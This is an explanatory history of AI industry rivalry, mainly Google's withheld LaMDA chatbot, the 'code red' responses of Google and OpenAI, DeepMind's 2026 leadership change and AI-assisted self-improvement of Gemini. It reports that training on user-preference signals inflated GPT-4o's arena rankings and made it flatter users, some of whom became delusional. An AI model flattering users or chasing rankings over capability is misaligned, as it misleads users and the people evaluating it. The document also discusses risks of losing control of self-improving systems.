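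The PaLM paper credits GPT-3 with first showing that very large language models could learn from a few examples, and it tests PaLM in the same way. GPT-3 clearly influenced how Brain's researchers measured success, but it is less clear that it caused Brain to build PaLM. Brain also used the project to test Pathways, Google's new software for training one model across several large groups of chips, and the project followed years of Brain's own work on bigger models. There is no story about PaLM's origins like the one about Gopher's change of size. Without GPT-3, Brain would probably still have trained a model like PaLM, though perhaps later, because its managers would have had less reason to let one team use so many chips.

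### Two labs sharing Google's chips

Google was by now paying for two separate efforts to build large language models. Brain and DeepMind had competed for its machines since at least 2017, if Sutskever was right that Brain's experiments were using up DeepMind's quotas. Hassabis has since said that combining Google's resources let it build the biggest models, instead of two or three versions in different parts of the company. Fortune (2026) also cites the need to pool compute as a reason for the 2023 merger of Brain and DeepMind, which came after ChatGPT.

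Judging by the compute used for these models, dividing the chips between Brain and DeepMind does not seem to have been the biggest drawback of the arrangement. Gopher and Chinchilla together used about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding that compute to PaLM's budget would have increased the budget by 43 percent and, by Kaplan's scaling law, reduced PaLM's loss by less than 2 percent.

Brain lost more by not using what DeepMind had learned. The Chinchilla and PaLM papers came out about a week apart, and PaLM was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that DeepMind had just shown to be wasteful. At twenty tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. DeepMind's formula is only a rough guide for a model trained on different data, but it puts PaLM's loss about 0.01 below Chinchilla's, even though PaLM used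 more than four times the compute. The smaller model's loss would have been about 0.05 below Chinchilla's.

It is unclear whether Brain's team knew about Chinchilla when it chose PaLM's size. The large cluster was probably busy well before DeepMind's paper came out, and Brain may have struggled to find as much good text as Chinchilla's result called for. But the two labs had the same owner, and DeepMind ran its experiments on Google's chips. If they had been one team, Brain's engineers would have had a better chance of hearing the result before they used the compute.

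## Why did ChatGPT and Gemini 3 each cause an emergency at the rival company?

Google kept its two labs apart for another year after that mistake, until OpenAI gave it a reason to hurry. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try. Within weeks Google's managers declared a "code red", an internal emergency that redirected staff to answer a rival. Altman declared a code red at OpenAI on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model. Google's emergency had little to do with science, since it already had a chatbot much like ChatGPT in 2022, but OpenAI's reasons in 2025 were more mixed.

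### Why Google withheld Meena and LaMDA

Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who worked on YouTube, started building a chatbot as a side project. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what became of it. The chatbot was first called Meena, and Google first described it publicly in January 2020, in the paper *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. De Freitas's team had trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. The paper's sample conversations are fluent, sometimes funny and sometimes slightly off. In one, somebody explains that he dresses well because he studied to be a fashion designer, and Meena asks whether he also studied to be a doctor.

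The team wanted to give outsiders limited access to the chatbot, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's product manager until 2020, says they thought it fell short of the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Pichai had announced those principles in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract.

Noam Shazeer, the Transformer inventor whose trillion-parameter plans had worried OpenAI's staff, then joined the project. The team renamed the program LaMDA and gave it more data and compute. Shazeer wrote a memo predicting that the chatbot could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, which draws on the Journal's reporting. He and De Freitas asked Google to let outside researchers use LaMDA, to build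 it into Google Assistant, and later to release a public demo. The Assistant team ran some experiments with it, but executives would not release it to the public.

When the two men prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay but did not promise to release their chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which makes chatbots that play characters such as Socrates. Shazeer later said they had decided they would have "more luck launching stuff as a startup".

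Google's executives had good reason to worry about false answers. Some tools built on LaMDA recommended restaurants that did not exist, according to people who tried them and spoke to the Journal. The company also feared for its reputation, because Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. In Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Nemade blames Tay's example and public relations worries for LaMDA's fate. Internal disputes made Google more cautious. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, said in late 2020 that Google had fired her over a paper on the risks of language models, which Google denied. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed that the program was sentient, says the company dropped the idea when his claim caused controversy inside Google,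 though he is not a neutral source on his own influence.

The third worry was about advertising, which brought in more than 80 percent of Google's revenue, mostly from people clicking links. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a competing start-up, said that if Google answers every query perfectly, "you won't click on any ads" (Grant and Metz, The New York Times, December 2022).

Google could protect this income by holding back its chatbot only while nobody else offered a good one. Once a rival did, people who preferred a chatbot would leave the search page, and Google would lose the clicks without gaining the users. ChatGPT could therefore change Google's decision even though Google's researchers already knew the methods. *LaMDA* (2022) cites both the GPT-3 paper and Kaplan's scaling laws.

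All three worries pointed to the same decision, so it is hard to say which mattered most. In September 2025 Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as adding that the program still had many problems and that people would not have been "okay with Google putting out that product". The plan for May 2022 gives his claim some support. But Google had refused Shazeer for about two years by the time he left, and Pichai would not promise him a release even to keep him.

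### The code red of 2022

Grant and Metz, who had a memo and an audio recording from inside Google, report that Pichai upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Managers reassigned staff, until a company conference planned for May, from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products. They told other employees to build tools that create images, as OpenAI's DALL-E did. One executive described the effort as make or break for Google's future. Moving Trust and Safety staff could have made the new products safer or just got them through review sooner, and Grant and Metz's article doesn't make clear which Google intended.

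Google's review council, a panel of executives that included Jeff Dean, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Page and Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, returned for several meetings at Pichai's invitation. They approved plans and suggested ways to add chatbot features to search. A January 2023 Times report, reprinted in Deccan Herald, describes these meetings and a slide presentation of Google's plans. The company intended to demonstrate a search engine with a chatbot that year and unveil more than 20 products, including a wallpaper maker for its phones, an app for viewing shoes in 3D and several tools for programmers. None of the slide content the Times describes concerns AGI, even though Page had alarmed Musk in 2015 by talking about digital life.

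In the same slides Google adjusted how much risk it would accept. For the chatbot in search, its priorities were to get facts right, ensure safety and get rid of misinformation. Its standard for other products was lower, and there it would try to limit hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them, for example by blocking certain words. It named copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks of the technology. LaMDA cannot have become much safer in the few weeks since ChatGPT's release, so these standards must have depended partly on what Google stood to lose by waiting.

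Google's spokeswoman continued to talk about testing the technology to ensure it was helpful and safe. An AP report in Fortune (2023) quotes her alongside an internal memo, first obtained by CNBC, that told one of Google's AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". Both statements may have been true, but the memo shows that the team was following a timetable set by OpenAI's release.

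### Bard and the merger of Brain and DeepMind

On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on technology De Freitas and Shazeer had worked on. The next day, Microsoft was due to present a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Peers, in *What Google's AI Catch-Up Reveals*, wrote that Google was "finally waking up". Google told the Journal that, because of all the excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. The previews of Bard and Bing that month both contained factual errors.

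Pichai told staff in an email the same month that some of Google's best products had not been first to market and had earned people's trust over time. This was a fair description of Google's history, but Google had just announced a chatbot it knew to be imperfect, the day before a competitor's event.

Google was still worried about its search business in the spring. Fortune (2023), citing the Times, reported that Google had gone into a "panic" when Samsung, whose phones run Google's Android system, considered making Bing its default search engine. Google was reacting to the prospect of losing revenue, well before anyone could show that ChatGPT had cost it any.

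In April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. In an interview described in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Hassabis called both groups world-class but said that having two was getting complicated, especially because even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects.

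His explanation fits the trend towards bigger training runs, but it does not explain why the merger happened in 2023. The two labs had been sharing Google's machines for years, and Google could have pooled their compute in 2021. ChatGPT best explains why Google's managers accepted the disruption of a merger when they did, though the shortage of compute was probably real too.

The merger also completed DeepMind's move away from the independence that Hassabis had sought with Project Mario. He was now running what he calls the "engine room" of Google, supplying models to Search, YouTube and Chrome. He told Fortune that Google had to recover the "shipping culture" of 10 to 15 years earlier and take calculated risks, and that if it did not disrupt itself, someone else would. He said this in February 2026, when Google was doing well, so he may have made the change sound more deliberate than it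 felt in 2023. Still, ChatGPT clearly changed Google's view of how cautiously to release AI, one of the four questions about AI's long-term future on which the labs had differed.

By December 2023 Google had Gemini, a model that matched ChatGPT on a series of tests. But early the next year its image generator depicted Vikings and Nazis as Black, because Google had overcorrected in trying to avoid offensive pictures. Later, AI answers in Google's search engine included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. The executives who had withheld Meena were right that such mistakes would embarrass Google, but the company survived them and kept releasing models.

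### OpenAI before Gemini 3

By late 2025 OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users and a valuation of $500 billion. Altman expected more compute to produce smarter models, which would attract more users. That summer and autumn he committed OpenAI to spending $1.4 trillion on data centres and chips. Axios' *Google, the sleeping AI giant, awakens* spreads this over eight years, or $175 billion a year. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to bring in nearly $10 billion in 2025. To pay for the compute it thought AGI required, it needed its chatbot business to keep growing very fast.

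Meanwhile, OpenAI's researchers were worried about pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its gains had shown signs of slowing, so they turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These models did better on hard questions but needed more time and compute, and they were of little help to someone who wanted to draft an email. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a divide inside the company between seeking popularity with consumers and seeking greatness in research.

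*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a blog post, reproduces more of the Journal's report. According to the Journal, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, and Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wanted more resources for ChatGPT. Simo told staff that people needed to discover ChatGPT's existing features before the company built new ones. OpenAI's researchers put AGI first. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the two aims conflicted, and said the company planned to distribute AGI's benefits by getting many people to use AI.

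ChatGPT was already in some trouble before Gemini 3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August to a lukewarm response, and many users complained that it was colder than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. A few weeks later Google's image generator, Nano Banana, became so popular that the Gemini app briefly passed ChatGPT at the top of the app store. OpenAI ranks its emergencies yellow, orange and red, according to PPC Land. In October its executives declared a code orange and told staff to focus on making ChatGPT grow faster. About a week before Gemini 3 came out, Axios privately asked leading AI executives which American rival they feared most, and all of them named Google.

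### Altman's two memos

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and added it to its search engine the same day. The model quickly passed OpenAI's on LM Arena, a website where people put the same question to two models and choose the answer they prefer.

Altman sent his staff two memos about Google that autumn. In the first, he warned that Google's progress could "create some temporary economic headwinds for our company" and said he expected the vibes to be rough for a bit, according to The Decoder, which took the quotations from The Information. But he told staff that OpenAI was catching up fast and still aimed at superintelligence, Sharma (2025) reports. Longport's *Ultraman internal letter exposed* adds that he wanted to concentrate on very ambitious technical bets even if OpenAI fell behind for a while. He was partly making an argument about AGI, asking researchers to accept a temporary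 setback for the sake of a larger goal.

Accounts disagree on when Altman sent it. Goldman dates it to the last week of November, but Sharma had described it by the morning of 24 November and places it shortly before Gemini 3's launch. Longport dates it to October. The earlier dates look more likely, and they would mean that Altman was alarmed by what he had heard about Google's model before the public had used it.

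Altman took a different line in his second memo, on 1 December, writing that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". Jin (2025), in *OpenAI's Altman declares 'code red' to better ChatGPT*, reported the memo from a copy the Journal had seen, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed it through people familiar with the matter. Altman wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) adds that he also wanted better image generation. He told staff that a new reasoning model, due the following week, was ahead of Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests.

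His top priority was "better use of user signals", so that OpenAI would lead rankings like LM Arena. OpenAI showed ChatGPT users pairs of answers millions of times a day and trained its models on which ones they picked. LM Arena compares models in much the same way, so such training tends to raise a model's score there whether or not it makes the model more capable. People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on these signals were not much better at science or reasoning in internal tests, but did far better than expected on LM Arena. The same training helped make GPT-4o flatter its users, some of whom became delusional during long conversations with it. OpenAI says it has since limited the influence of user feedback on training.

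A lab measuring its progress towards AGI would not choose this target first. Altman was trying to keep people using ChatGPT. Within weeks, the pressure of the code red seems to have moved him from being willing to fall behind for the sake of ambitious research to siding with Simo and Friar. The shift may be smaller than it looks, because the reports quote only parts of both memos, and a chief executive will say different things when reassuring researchers than when giving orders about a product.

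### Eight weeks on ChatGPT

Altman told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks, including Sora, OpenAI's video generator. He postponed advertising, shopping features and some work on agents (programs that carry out tasks for users). Managers held daily calls and temporarily moved people between teams, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Several of the postponed projects were supposed to earn money, so Altman evidently thought losing users to Google would hurt OpenAI more than delaying ads.

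OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Journal reported that executives had overruled some employees who asked for more time to improve it. Simo said that the model had been in development for months and that its timing was not directly related to the code red, though the extra resources and focus had helped. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 put OpenAI back on top of many closely watched tests. A new image generator followed on 16 December. The company planned to end the emergency in late January, after a second large update to ChatGPT.

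A code red was less unusual at OpenAI than it had been at Google. OpenAI had declared them before, over the Chinese lab DeepSeek and over Anthropic's Claude. Simo described the practice as a way to tell the company what to put first and what to drop. Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described it as a push to improve the models faster in certain areas. One employee who worked on ChatGPT told Kahn and colleagues that the staff had been getting distracted and that the narrower focus was good for his team. Altman sounded more alarmed. He has said, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen," and compared new competitors to a pandemic that a company has to fight early.

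Some of the narrowing lasted. Altman, Simo and Friar later reviewed the company's projects to decide which were working. DT Next's *High-wire act* reports that Simo also used the term "code red" for the need to catch up with Anthropic and others in tools for work. Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI was concentrating on text models because it builds Sora very differently from its GPT models, and pursuing both was very hard. Before the code red, Altman's critics had complained that he was reluctant to limit what the company tried to do.

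OpenAI did not stop Google's growth. Google said in May 2026 that Gemini had 900 million regular users, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Google's own figure does not show how many of those users had left ChatGPT.

### How a release acts on a rival

A release can show a rival that a method works, though there is better evidence of this for Gemini 3 than for ChatGPT. Google said that Gemini 3's improvement came from both pre-training and the later stages of training. This surprised many people in the industry, who thought pre-training could bring little further improvement. Kahn and colleagues mention rumours that several of OpenAI's large pre-training runs in 2025 had produced models no better than their predecessors. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information also reported that OpenAI had struggled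 with pre-training, and noted that many researchers consider it the key to models that can handle subjects outside their training data. That ability matters for AGI as well as for sales, because a model that only repeats what it has seen could not do original research.

OpenAI may have changed its research as a result. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Runs Back to Scaling Laws* connects the code red with a model code-named Garlic, which Kahn and colleagues identify as GPT-5.2. But Simo said GPT-5.2 had been in development for months, which makes it less likely that Gemini 3 prompted it. OpenAI said only that it had improved "all phases of training". Google had not published its training recipe, so OpenAI could infer from Gemini 3 that pre-training still worked, but not how Google had made it work.

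For Google, ChatGPT was mainly evidence that people wanted chatbots. Shazeer had told his managers that people would use a chatbot in place of a search engine, but they had no proof that he was right until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Both companies also feared for their revenue. Google had more to lose in 2022, when its search business brought in $149 billion a year, but OpenAI was in a weaker position in 2025 because it had to keep raising money to cover its losses. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google's models became better, OpenAI could lose its business selling model access to developers, and that Google might also give Gemini away. Google could pay for this with its search profits. Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025) lists Wall Street, chatbot users and Google as the sources of pressure on Altman. These pressures were connected,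 because investors judged OpenAI partly by how many users it might lose to Google.

ChatGPT's losses to Gemini were modest. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell from just over 6 billion in October 2025 to 5.84 billion in November, while visits to Gemini's rose by 14 percent to 1.35 billion. ChatGPT still had more than four times as many visits. Gemini 3 was available for less than two weeks of November, and Gemini's app had already grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by October. Gemini 3 therefore added to a problem that OpenAI already had. Among businesses, the investment firm Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's market share at 27 percent, Google's at 21 and Anthropic's at 40. OpenAI disputes these numbers and points out that Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

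There is little sign that either release drew staff away from the rival company. Shazeer and De Freitas left Google a year before ChatGPT because Google would not release their work. Google eventually spent $2.7 billion to rehire Shazeer. Dozens of leading researchers left OpenAI around 2025, but Goldman reports that they went to Meta and Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, rather than to Google.

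ChatGPT most clearly changed Google's view of what the public would tolerate. It made things up, as LaMDA did, and millions of people used it anyway. Within two months Google had lowered its standards for some of its products. Pichai recognised that the comparison with a start-up was limited, because people expect accurate answers from Google. OpenAI learned nothing comparable from Gemini 3. It already knew from its own users that they would accept a flattering chatbot and complain when the flattery was removed.

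Google's managers responded to ChatGPT by discussing search, advertising and new products, and the published parts of their memos and slides contain no argument that AGI had come closer. Altman wrote about superintelligence in his first memo of autumn 2025, but the orders he gave in his second were about ChatGPT. He may still have defended ChatGPT for the sake of AGI, since its users were helping to pay for the compute. That makes commercial need and the pursuit of AGI harder to tell apart at OpenAI than at Google, which would have had to defend its search business even if nobody there had believed in AGI.

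## Did rivals' coding models change Google's route to AGI?

Google led the field only briefly after it released Gemini 3. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead again, largely because their models were better at writing software. Besides sales, executives who expect AGI care about coding because an AI that programs well can help build a better AI. Hassabis had usually stressed other things that models lacked. During 2026 Google put more people on coding and Hassabis gave up running DeepMind. His successor then said that Gemini had become one of the main tools for building the next Gemini.

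### Two routes to AGI

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who joined DeepMind in 2012 and now runs it, described the steps in a DeepMind podcast in November 2026. According to a summary of his account in DeepTech深科技's Chinese article *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), a lab explores new data, designs and algorithms, forms a hypothesis, runs an experiment, and uses the results to train and select candidate models. The loop would be closed if AI could do all of this alone and the new model could then start the next round.

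Coding is a natural place to start because AI experiments are computer programs. Code is also easy to grade, since a lab can run tests on it and use the result, pass or fail, as the reward in reinforcement learning.

How much self-improvement would speed up research depends on what limits each round of development. Suppose a lab takes 12 months to develop a model, and each new model shortens the next round by 20 percent. The rounds would take 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7, and any number of them would fit into less than five years (12 ÷ 0.2 = 60 months). But if each round includes three months of work that AI cannot shorten, such as waiting for a training run to finish, no round can take less than three months. The gains may also shrink as the easy improvements run out.

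The gains Google has published are modest. AlphaEvolve, a system it announced in 2025, uses Gemini to write code, tests the results automatically and keeps modifying the best versions. Google says AlphaEvolve found a scheduling method that freed about 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also made one operation in Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut training time by about 1 percent. A 1 percent saving is worth a lot of money when a model costs billions of dollars to develop, but ten such savings would cut training time by less than 10 percent.

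The other route is to build a world model, which learns to predict how an environment behaves rather than only the next piece of text. An AI with a good world model could predict the result of an action before taking it. World models address Hassabis's old concern that language models lack grounding. Kavukcuoglu gives the example of a video generator that shows water falling convincingly. An engineer would also need the water's speed and pressure, which are much harder to calculate.

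A lab can pursue both routes, and people who bet on self-improvement expect it to supply whatever else AGI requires. Alberto says in his newsletter essay *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* that OpenAI and Anthropic trust better models with enough compute to find any new architecture they need. The main doubt is whether AI can have a new idea of that kind. Hannah Fry, the mathematician who interviewed Kavukcuoglu for the podcast, compared today's agents to climbers who are good at climbing one mountain but may never discover a higher one. For example, they might have kept improving older networks without ever inventing the Transformer. Kavukcuoglu thinks AI could make such a leap but admitted he had not seen one.

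### What the leaders have said about them

In January 2025, Hassabis raised much the same doubt as Fry, telling Kantrowitz in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025) that models lacked reasoning, long-term memory and the ability to plan at several levels. He said they could play Go like a champion, but asked whether a system could invent the game. That May, in Kantrowitz's *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics* (2025), he said AGI might need "one or two more new breakthroughs", and that a lab should push known methods to their limit while looking for the next breakthrough.

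These remarks fit an interest in world models, but they don't rule out automated research. The claim that Hassabis prefers world models to automated research comes mainly from outsiders. Alberto argues it at length. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, wrote in August 2026 that Hassabis considered directions like world models more important to his long-term goal than coding, even if they mattered less for competition.

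Brin has been more enthusiastic about self-improvement. In a February 2025 memo to Gemini's staff, reported by The New York Times, he wrote that the final race to AGI was under way. He urged them to use Google's own AI for more of their coding, because he expected AGI to come from AI that improved itself. In the May interview he guessed that better algorithms would matter even more than additional compute.

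Kavukcuoglu's views combine the two routes. In an interview described in Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*, he called software engineering "the most critical domain" because so much else depends on it. He also agrees with Yann LeCun, his doctoral adviser and a well-known critic of language models, that AI must understand the physical world. He expects Google to be using a different architecture in five years, though he values the present one.

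OpenAI's Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own development. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, OpenAI had recently hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, to lead its work on recursive self-improvement. People still chose the research goals and checked the results. DeepTech深科技 cites an internal OpenAI study of research and development tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate at doing them alone rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. The company had also prioritized its text models over Sora, its video generator, for practical reasons.

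Altman's singularity is a much looser idea than the closed loop Kavukcuoglu described. An agent that fails half of its two-to-four-hour tasks is useful to a researcher but could not run a lab.

### Google's late turn to coding

Google did not make coding a priority in the months after Brin's first memo. An unnamed DeepMind engineer, quoted by Nolan (2026) in the Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, traced the problem to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. If the engineer is right, competition with ChatGPT at first drew Google away from the route Brin favoured. Cai, in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters report based on seven sources, writes that a shortage of compute and disagreements between Gemini's many project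 leaders also left fewer resources for coding.

In April 2026 Brin sent engineers and researchers another memo. He wrote that to win "the final sprint" Google had to close the gap in agents and turn its models into "primary developers" of code, according to TechRadar's *We must urgently bridge the gap*, which cites The Information. DeepMind's researchers reportedly thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than their own. Google set up a coding "strike team" led by Sebastian Borgeaud, a co-author of the Gopher and Chinchilla papers, with Brin and Kavukcuoglu directly involved.

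Some of the strike team's work was not meant for customers. Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* reports that Google was putting more emphasis on models trained on its private code. Google cannot release those models, but its engineers can use them, and they can help improve the models it does release. Mishra (2026), in *Google assembling 'coding strike team' to rival Anthropic*, adds that the team hoped to turn coding models into AI researchers that could automate all research and development. Mishra's item is only a few lines long and summarises The Information, so it is weak evidence that the team had this goal. Still, the emphasis on internal tools suggests that Google wanted faster research as well as a better product.

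The same month, Brin urged DeepMind to move faster at a town hall with hundreds of employees, as Anthropic was pulling ahead with a preview of Claude Mythos, a powerful new model. One of Cai's sources says Brin also used his standing as a co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement. He holds no executive title, so he had to persuade managers rather than give orders.

The town hall and the strike team are the best evidence that a rival's coding models changed what Google did. Brin already had the idea, since his first memo came more than a year earlier, but the push for resources intensified only once Anthropic was visibly ahead. OpenAI had reacted to Anthropic too. Alberto reports that Simo called Anthropic's gains among businesses "a wake-up call" in March and cancelled what she called side quests.

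Google presented its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in May and promised it for June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. Internal tests had shown the model trailing its rivals in areas such as coding, according to Cai. Three of the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the delays on Google's neglect of coding.

Google also lost researchers. Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini and whom Google had spent so much to rehire, announced in June that he was leaving for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, said he was joining Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. Employees told Nolan that researchers were leaving because they had aggressive offers from rivals, were frustrated at being behind, and wanted shares in companies about to go public. There is no good evidence that Shazeer or Jumper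 left over the route to AGI.

### The reorganisation of 5 August 2026

On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and final decisions. His title was senior vice president rather than chief executive, and he reported to Pichai.

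Hassabis told staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time to "focus on the big picture", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In the same announcement, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* by Pichai and Hassabis (2026), Pichai wrote that they had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on shaping the future of AGI. He also told staff to "accelerate all this work". The Free Press Journal published the full text of his memo in *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*.

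Dean left the same day after 27 years at Google. He founded Discovery Loop with Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and his long-time collaborator Sanjay Ghemawat. Dean and Vinyals had been Gemini's two original technical leaders. Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist* notes that, with Shazeer already at OpenAI, Google had lost all three people who had recently led Gemini's development together. Google said the moves by Hassabis and Dean were not connected.

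Discovery Loop plans to automate scientific experiments, beginning with experiments on its own machine learning algorithms. In The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers* (2026), Dean says the founders "were all starting to see the possibility" of automating such work. Vinyals adds that today's models are not very good at coming up with new ideas to try, and that the company will concentrate on this. Dean and Vinyals had helped lead Gemini, and they believed in self-improvement strongly enough to start a company around it. Because they left just as Brin was pushing Google in the same direction, it is hard to describe the reorganisation as a defeat for people who doubted self-improvement.

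Dean told The New York Times that outside a public company he could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. But Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and supplies its computing power, so it may still benefit from what Dean finds.

### Why Google changed its leaders

Rivals were putting pressure on Google. Its flagship model was late, star researchers had left, and investors were worried. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that when something is badly underperforming, Google usually responds with "a huge reorg" that moves compute and priorities around. Google did not attribute the change to model delays.

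But Kavukcuoglu was an odd person to promote if Google wanted to punish somebody for falling behind. Five of Cai's sources said he had been overseeing Gemini's development for more than a year. Hassabis had handed most of that work to deputies shortly after the project began in 2023. The models that disappointed Google in 2026 were thus made largely under Kavukcuoglu. Google's managers may have promoted him because they thought divided authority had held him back, or because they cared about something besides the models' scores.

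Commercial integration is a plausible explanation. In 2025 Pichai had made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, to put Gemini into the company's products. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Google's headquarters in California. He was already DeepMind's main contact with the cloud business, which sells AI to other companies. Leaders in the cloud division hoped his appointment would ease their disputes with DeepMind over scarce TPUs. The day after the reorganisation, DeepMind's staff learned at a meeting that several nontechnical teams would move into Google's corporate structure.

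Pichai had already wanted this kind of control during Project Mario, when he refused to give DeepMind independence. A recent rival is therefore not needed to explain Google's wish to integrate DeepMind, and that wish explains well why the new structure has no separate chief executive at DeepMind. Google disputes that power has shifted to California and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. The employees who disagree spoke anonymously and had reason to fear the change, but Cai's account of teams being moved is specific and comes from two people.

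Hassabis's preference probably explains the job he took. He has always been more interested in science than in products, and in a post quoted in AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026), he said the role would let him work on long-term strategy and on curing disease. Departing chief executives usually say something like this whether or not they chose to leave, but there is older evidence in his case. He had already withdrawn from the daily management of Gemini three years earlier. One engineer said he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google replied that Hassabis is often in the London office, where he is based, and regularly visits headquarters.

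The delays and departures of that summer are a better explanation than a wish to do science for why Google acted in August. A wish to do science also does not explain why Google left the chief executive's post empty. Hassabis may have wanted for years to leave, and Pichai may have wanted closer control for even longer, but they had less reason to disturb DeepMind while Gemini was ahead.

Hassabis concluded from Project Mario that influence inside a company matters more than legal structure, and the new arrangement also tests that view. He can still advise on models and research, but he has few direct reports, and Kavukcuoglu can overrule him on what DeepMind does.

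### Gemini 4 and the claim of self-improvement

Google's models improved quickly that autumn. The company released four versions of Gemini 4, called Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, in about seven weeks. Carbon is for long, difficult projects, Hydrogen is for quick everyday work, and Neon, announced on 18 November, sits between them. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports a score of 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Neon ranked third overall with that score, and first on the same firm's index for coding agents.

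Google chose which results to publish, and Artificial Analysis was less impressed by Neon than Google was. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Artificial Analysis called Neon's gain over Carbon small, with a cost per task about 17 percent lower. But the coding result matters because coding had held back Gemini 3.5 Pro.

At the end of November Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that the recovery, with its better models and faster releases, was due partly to recursive self-improvement. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Kavukcuoglu called being at the frontier "priority zero" and said AGI remained DeepMind's guiding ambition. He also said that Google would never entirely give up human oversight, because of the danger of losing control of a superintelligent system.

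Kavukcuoglu did not say how much of the improvement came from AI. According to DeepTech深科技, agents now control some of the compute for Gemini research and run experiments on it by themselves. He expects their share to grow but gave no figure for it. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that he did not describe the size of the gains or the full training process, and that Gemini cannot be assumed to develop its successor alone. Nobody outside Google appears to have checked how much of the work is automated.

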